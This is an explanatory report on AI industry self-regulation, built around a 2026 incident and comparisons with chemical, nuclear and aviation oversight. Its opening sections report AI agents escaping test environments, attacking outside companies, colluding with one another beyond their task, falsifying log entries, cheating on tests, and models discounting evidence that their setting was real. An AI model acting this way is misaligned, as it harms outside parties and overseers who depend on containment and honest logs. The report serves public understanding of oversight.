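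Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar incidents. Anthropic and Meta admitted theirs after OpenAI did, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between July 30 and September 9 and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

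The incidents had different causes. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI's models had got past barriers. Better checks on test settings might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, while OpenAI also needed stronger isolation. One company's carelessness does not easily explain incidents that affected four leading developers in one summer.

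### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI brought in outside investigators on July 29. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at its offices and spoke in depth with nine of its researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents took part even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that the agents had falsified as experiments. This matters for all future audits because auditors usually start from the logs.

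METR could answer only the seven questions it had agreed with OpenAI. These covered which models took part, what they did and why, but not the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. The investigators therefore had no mandate to find out who at OpenAI had known what in May. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

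The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

In a footnote, METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission is to its credit, and any evaluator that depends on future invitations will have the same problem. A reader commenting on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, and wanted a law to compel such access if companies refused it. OpenAI had been more generous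 with data than with scope. It invited the team back twice when they found gaps, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300.

### Warnings before the incident

A month later, the New York Times published a story about what METR had not been free to examine. Months before the break-in, two employees had emailed top executives, warning that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the Straits Times reprint, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra safety measures followed.

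杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same story, included OpenAI's reply. A spokesman said the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but recognised that it needed to improve faster. The summary also described more than ten episodes of misbehaviour by OpenAI's systems, including attempts to break into US government websites.

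The Times reporters had seen the emails, which makes their story stronger than one based on memories. But the employees were anonymous, and the executives' short reply about deadlines may not have given all their reasons. The employees had also warned about monitoring in general and had not predicted this attack.

Even so, the emails suggest that the account OpenAI gave in August was incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as a list of signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely blamed poor communication, saying that one team saw something and the right leaders never grasped it. OpenAI has written clearer rules for passing on alarms, which should help with that problem. They would not have helped the two employees, because their concern did reach the company's top leaders, who put a release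 date first.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI did accept costs and delays after the incident. It quarantined the main model and paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reported on August 18 that the pause would last two weeks. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. The company reported "significant cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure.

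It also extended its monitors to all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened in June.

These measures did not prevent another failure. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI described what it had changed since. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the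 company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

The pauses are the best evidence in this group that a company will stop without a legal order. They were short, but each day gave rivals a chance to catch up, and cancelling a finished model wastes the money spent on it. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. By July 19 its agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, which was a problem for the company whether or not it cared about the public. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model threatened only other people.

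Both pauses also came after a model had already escaped. A capability threshold should make a company stop beforehand.

### Three dismissals

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), all three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, called this a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR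 was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he had done it. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts may be partly true. A researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something the rules forbid. An outsider cannot settle the question without seeing the messages, which are presumably confidential.

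METR learned a good deal from OpenAI's researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the data and what might be missing. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a researcher who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs over their handling of information is likely to answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously, or to ask a lawyer first. Embedded evaluators depend less on researchers' help because they can look at internal systems themselves, but they still need somebody to tell them where to look.

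Agreeing on written rules before an evaluation starts would reduce the danger. The rules could list what staff may share, let evaluators approach any employee in private, and send disputes to someone outside the company's management. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These promises are useful, but they don't specify how much confidential detail an employee may give an evaluator.

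OpenAI has also broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gave the case for this change, which is that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, whereas analysts who sit beside the engineers may be heard. But those analysts may also end up answering to managers with launch dates to meet, and the two employees' emails had already conflicted with launch dates.

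### Cases that outsiders never see

Outsiders know only about the cases that somebody detected and made public. Because of this selection bias, a tally of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay against a withdrawn promise and dismissed warnings would mean little.

The bias affects some kinds of cases more than others. Companies like to announce their own restraint, and anyone can find a rewritten policy by comparing the old and new versions. But an escape during testing becomes public only if somebody notices it and decides to disclose it. OpenAI's became public partly because the agents attacked a company that was good at detecting intruders and willing to report the intrusion. If the agents had attacked a small firm with poor security, the first alarm might have been the one in OpenAI's own network on July 19, and nobody outside OpenAI would have been asking questions.

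Counts of disclosed incidents can mislead. Suppose that models escape from company A's tests 10 times in a year, and the company notices and discloses 8 of the escapes. Models escape from company B's tests 20 times, but it notices only 4 and discloses 2. The public sees eight incidents at A and two at B, so A looks four times as dangerous even though it had half as many escapes. The Times story described OpenAI as having the most incidents of this kind. Its models may behave worse, but a company would also appear to have more incidents if it searched its logs more thoroughly or if its employees talked to reporters. The lack of a comparable disclosure from other developers does not show that their models stayed contained.

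Anthropic and Meta came forward only after OpenAI had. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to search their records, or made it less embarrassing to publish what they already knew. Either way, a company's silence before July was poor evidence that nothing had happened. Public criticism can also discourage disclosure. OpenAI's disclosure led to months of hostile coverage that a company with the same findings would have avoided by keeping quiet.

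## What self-regulation achieved in other dangerous industries

Researchers can more easily get past a company's silence in industries where the law makes companies report the harm they do. Since 1987, larger US factories have had to report their yearly releases of a long list of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Researchers used those figures to check whether companies that joined a voluntary safety programme reduced their pollution faster than companies that stayed out. Nobody can make that comparison for AI yet, so the best measurements of what self-regulation does come from older industries.

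### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. In October 1989, the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

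The codes specified what companies had to do, but not what results they had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade. AI safety frameworks give companies much the same freedom.

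King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, counting a pound of the most dangerous substances 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. Without this adjustment, members would have looked bad because they tended to be large and to work in dirtier branches of the industry.

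Members improved more slowly than non-members. They fell behind comparable companies by 0.045 a year, on a scale where companies' yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. A comparison over time gave a similar result. Before the programme, the association's members had been cutting their total emissions at about the same rate as other companies. From 1990, non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' cuts grew by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to them.

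The finding that members did worse is less certain than these numbers make it look. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme was meant to make members improve faster, and King and Lenox's finding of no sign that they did is more reliable.

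They attribute this to Responsible Care's lack of real penalties. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to join, and outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort. A company could therefore use membership as a kind of insurance, pointing to it after an accident as proof of good intentions. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study of Responsible Care, had already identified collective action problems in the programme.

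King and Lenox also point out that the chemical companies were protecting their reputation, unlike fishermen who limit their catch to protect the fish they live on. A trade association can protect a reputation by reducing pollution or by improving public relations, and public relations may be cheaper. AI companies that act together after an embarrassing incident face the same choice.

The study measured routine emissions because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. If Responsible Care prevented a second Bhopal without reducing everyday pollution, these data would not show it. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

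By then Responsible Care was changing. An industry representative told the newspaper that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party checks. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report according to which King and Lenox's research contributed directly to the reform. In the Tuck piece, King concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure groups or the threat of government regulation, have impartial checks on compliance, and give members somewhere to negotiate new rules. Responsible Care held many meetings from the start, but it took more than ten years and a critical study for it to adopt outside checks.

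### When companies follow through

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied how public inspectors affect whether companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They looked at US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding their own violations and reporting them to the EPA, which reduces penalties for companies that do so. The study examined which of these plants then complied better with the law.

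Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Both findings make sense if the plants' managers had mixed motives. Managers who want to obey the law can justify the cost more easily when inspectors also visit their competitors. But if they commit only to escape a threatened penalty, they have less reason to follow through once they have signed.

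This complicates Braithwaite's argument that self-regulation needs a credible threat behind it. A general expectation of inspection seems to help, but a promise made under direct pressure may be worth less. That is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the White House Accord, which companies signed soon after the summer's break-ins.

Short and Toffel also found that plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation did least for the companies that most needed to change. They concluded that it can make use of a company's good intentions but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The study was observational, and regulators do not choose at random which plants to watch, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of plants they watched most closely.

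### Auditors who stopped working for the polluter

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence about auditors. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the formal safeguards were otherwise strict. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports.

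*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the board in 2009 and 2010 to test a different arrangement. The researchers took all 473 plants subject to audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

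| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Announced chance of a repeat measurement | None | 20% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors often charged less for an audit than the measurements cost to take, so some probably never took them. The results for soot and other fine particles were especially suspicious. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and placed 73% of them just below it. When the engineering colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

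The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the evaluation. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few plants under the old rules that had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated effect shrank by up to half but remained statistically significant.

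The dirtiest plants probably reacted most because the pollution control board kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. The more honest audits would have achieved much less if the board had not acted on them. The Accord asks for external auditors, but no public authority is ready to act on their findings as the board did.

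The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show which part mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if the fee comes from a central fund.

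This last point matters for AI because even an evaluator funded by donations, such as METR, depends on companies to invite it to do evaluations. A reputation for leniency was valuable to an auditor in Gujarat for similar reasons. Rules against owning shares or taking fees are worth having, but they don't remove the incentive to be lenient.

Some of the Gujarat reform would be hard to copy for AI. Regulators could draw on 42 auditing firms in the first year, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. The auditors measured known pollutants against a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement with the same equipment. An AI evaluator often has to decide what to measure. AI tests are easier to repeat in one respect, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas the smoke from a chimney changes from day to day.

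The pollution control board approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the evaluation. Software now assigns auditors across the state, so that neither plants nor officials can choose them.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The chemical industry shows that self-regulation can fail, but people who think AI companies can regulate themselves more often cite nuclear power and aviation. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford study, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons from both. They argue that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum can use companies' expertise without burdening them excessively, and they make recommendations to such bodies and to national regulators. They chose nuclear power and aviation partly because industry groups had been key to making both safer,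 so the two cases can show how self-regulation succeeds, but not how often it does.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had at first made a similar mistake, but nobody had passed the lesson on effectively. Within nine months of the accident, the US electricity companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and share such lessons.

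INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know where problems are likely to go unnoticed. INPO rates each plant, and at a yearly meeting the chief executives have seen how their plants compare with everyone else's. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' position after Three Mile Island, when another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

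A bad inspection can cost a company money as well as embarrass it, long before any accident. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains, INPO has close links with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the industry owns, and the insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. US law also requires all reactor operators to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers, so each operator has a financial reason to care how carefully the others work.

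INPO could also call on the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO does not normally publish its ratings, but King and Lenox report that it had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. Each time the commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored its peers therefore risked losing permission to run its plant, a much stronger penalty than expulsion from a trade association.

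*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but stresses that federal regulators provide an important check. Reactors became more reliable after 1979, and unplanned emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every US operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years. Researchers who studied only Responsible Care's members would have seen pollution fall and might have credited the programme.

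Both INPO's inspectors and the commission's missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly on that approach. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

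Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs the system, removes the reporters' names and publishes warnings. NASA cannot punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, but it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly, so pilots have a good reason to admit an error that nobody else noticed. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

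Airlines later added programmes of their own, including routine analysis of data from flight recorders. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies the causes of past accidents and agrees on the measures most likely to prevent new ones. It aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and it reported a reduction of 83%. As with INPO, the team's contribution is hard to separate from other causes, such as better warning equipment in cockpits. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) concludes that companies should share safety data and not compete on safety.

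Voluntary programmes are only part of aviation's system. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that the National Transportation Safety Board can visit crash sites, see flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff. The board cannot make rules, but the FAA can, and it required stronger cockpit doors after the September 11, 2001 attacks and stricter qualifications for co-pilots after a Colgan Air crash. Airlines that share data voluntarily know that a serious accident will bring an investigation they cannot refuse.

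Commercial pressure has still caused disasters where the state relied too heavily on a manufacturer. The FAA delegated much of the safety approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees while Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Asking a manufacturer to delay its most important product is much harder than sharing reports about cockpit mistakes, and it is closer to the problem AI companies face.

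Confidential reporting seems well suited to near misses in AI. If OpenAI had reported the first signs of trouble with its agents to a neutral body in May 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google could have checked their own test environments sooner. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the aviation system, partly to give insurers the data they lack.

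The protection for people who report would be harder to copy. A pilot who reports gets a promise of leniency from the agency that could otherwise punish him. An AI researcher mainly has to fear his employer, and a government database cannot protect him from being fired for mishandling sensitive information, which is the reason OpenAI gave for firing the three safety researchers.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

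| | US chemical industry | US nuclear power | US aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 1,500 | A few dozen | Dozens of airlines and a few large manufacturers | About ten |
| What one company's accident costs the others | Reputation | Reputation, insurance payments and possibly new restrictions | Passengers, and new rules | Reputation, and possibly new laws |
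| Agreed measures of safety | Toxic emissions, but not the risk of disaster | Unplanned shutdowns and other operating data | Accidents per flight | None for catastrophic risk |
| Foreign competition | Strong | Very little in selling electricity | Strong, under common international standards | Strong, especially between the US and China |
| Time in which products change | Years | Decades | Decades | Months |

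AI's main advantage for self-regulation is that it has few companies. King and Lenox explain that in a small group, one member may value a shared benefit enough to contribute more than its share. A large chemical company like DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that joining its self-regulation program made sense even if others did not do their part. Anthropic may have had a similar reason for its decision to delay a training run. A dozen chief executives can also meet in one room, as INPO's members do, and the others would notice if one company fell behind.

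*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies share the risk of an accident much as nuclear operators do, since a single disaster could turn the public against the whole industry. That is plausible for a catastrophe, but a smaller accident may help a company's rivals. A customer who loses trust in one AI model can switch to a rival's within minutes, whereas a town that fears nuclear power does not want a reactor from any company.

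A shared risk does not automatically make companies careful. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a careless company bears only part of the harm. Chemical companies were in this position, and Responsible Care did not solve the problem. In nuclear power, inspectors could see which plant was careless, and an insurer and a regulator could penalize it. AI companies have begun to let evaluators in, but they have no common insurer that charges more after a bad evaluation.

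The lack of an agreed measure is a more basic obstacle. If one reactor has one unplanned shutdown in a year and another has six, their chief executives may argue about the reasons but not about which number is better. Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* examines nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals for lessons because AI risk management is much younger. AI companies could start by counting simple events, such as escapes from a test environment or attempts to disable monitoring. Those counts would partly reflect how hard each company looks. NASA has a similar problem with pilots' reports and warns against using them to estimate how common a hazard is. The reports are still valuable because even one can reveal a hazard nobody knew about.

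Nuclear power is an encouraging example of cooperation across borders. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, Western and Soviet operators helped to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which began work in 1989, before the Cold War ended. But an American electricity company lost no customers by helping a Soviet plant run safely. US utilities at the time competed little even with one another, because most had a local monopoly and public commissions set their prices. King and Lenox list this weak competition among the reasons why INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not. AI companies compete directly, so the easiest lessons to share with China are probably those about isolating a test environment, since they reveal little about how to train a model.

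An industry body can act faster than a state regulator. The electricity companies set up INPO within nine months, but after a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took until 1980 to issue new fire safety rules. Speed would be valuable in AI, where a new model may appear before a regulator has finished consulting on the last one. But INPO could study the same reactors for decades, and its inspectors could return after two years to check whether a plant had fixed its faults. An AI company would have replaced its model several times in two years, so evaluators would need to be based at the company.

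## Agreements among rivals to slow down, and competition law

The US electricity companies that founded INPO agreed to inspect one another's reactors and share what they learned, but they never had to agree to generate less electricity. In 2026, the leading AI companies began discussing a joint limit on how fast or how far they improve their main product. Such a limit could keep a careful company from falling behind its rivals, but US competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell.

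### From a staff petition to a proposed limit

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Altman saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. In early September, according to Outlook Business, Pachocki argued that AI companies could not deal with the risks alone and called for common safety standards.

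Amodei's essay of September 12 turned the idea into a plan with three steps. Companies would first let in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, limited to what could be verified. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spend it on alignment. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

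The second step requires rivals to agree, and Amodei accepted that parts of it would need government support. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work.

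On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that did not.

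### What a joint limit has to settle

Those gaps matter because a limit with no number, no inspector and no penalty would depend almost entirely on companies' good intentions. The companies also have to decide what to cap. Computing power is the easiest to cap, since large training runs need many expensive chips that an inspector can count. But companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed cap would restrain them less over time.

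A cap on releases would be easy to check, but it would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build a better one. The remaining option, a cap on capability, comes closest to what people worry about but is the hardest to measure.

Companies that agree to slow down would find it hard to penalise a member that breaks the agreement. They could publicise the breach, or they could go back to racing, which would endanger everyone else. They could also agree to cut the offender off from chips or cloud computing, but that would be a group boycott, which competition law also restricts. Enforcing the agreement more effectively may therefore increase the companies' legal risk.

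### Perplexity, the suggested yardstick

OpenAI proposes to measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Testers give the model text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If that probability is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

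When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the reciprocal of their geometric mean. Suppose a model gives the first correct word a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4, so the perplexity is again 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 in this example. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score.

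Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques for improving AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a huge amount of data. If so, companies should track how well their models predict. They can measure this as soon as pretraining ends, before staff or customers have used the model. Because testers take the score from the raw model, it is probably less distorted by models behaving better when they recognise a test.

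Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability given to the correct next fragment rose from 37% to 47%. A limit based on this score would need very precise measurement, because such a small difference separates GPT-3.5 from models that began to solve open problems.

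Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores also shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Publishing them may increase the risk to the public too, since knowing where competitors stand raises the average risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies can easily game it, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

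His best evidence is that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The whole difference came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Under a limit on perplexity, the two models would have counted as equally capable. Kaplan warned that companies barred from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to cheat on a test, and training that rewards high scores could plausibly encourage that kind of behaviour.

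The scores also can't be compared between companies, because each company tests its models on its own code. Suppose the same model has a perplexity of 2 on company A's repetitive code and 3 on company B's more varied code. With a floor of 2.5, the model would violate the limit at A but not at B. One remedy is to test every company's models on the same text, which a neutral body would keep secret so that companies couldn't train on it. Embedded evaluators could run the test without giving the companies the text.

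One early estimate suggests that a perplexity limit would slow progress by only about half. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models of equal perplexity released at different times. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If a limit prevented improvements to the first stage of training, those companies would also have much more reason to improve the later stages, so progress might slow by less than half.

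Perplexity can still be useful despite these objections. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR staff member doubted that it was the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone. By Kaplan's own account, Pachocki had suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using perplexity by itself. A limit could combine perplexity with a cap on the computing power used for reinforcement learning and with evaluators' tests of dangerous abilities. But each extra measure gives the companies something else to argue about.

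### Why US law separates standards from slowdowns

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that independently decides to delay its own model doesn't break this rule. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", which means that courts don't ask whether the result was reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by examining whether the agreement helps or harms competition overall.

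Agreements on technical standards usually get the more lenient treatment because they often help competition. If all makers of smoke alarms use the same test, buyers can compare alarms and a new company knows what its alarms must achieve. Each maker still decides what to sell, when and at what price. If the same makers agreed not to sell any new alarm before next year, they would no longer each decide when to release one, and buyers would lose the benefit of competition between them.

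| What AI companies might do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Companies develop a common safety test and let anyone use it | Rule of reason, and usually lawful |
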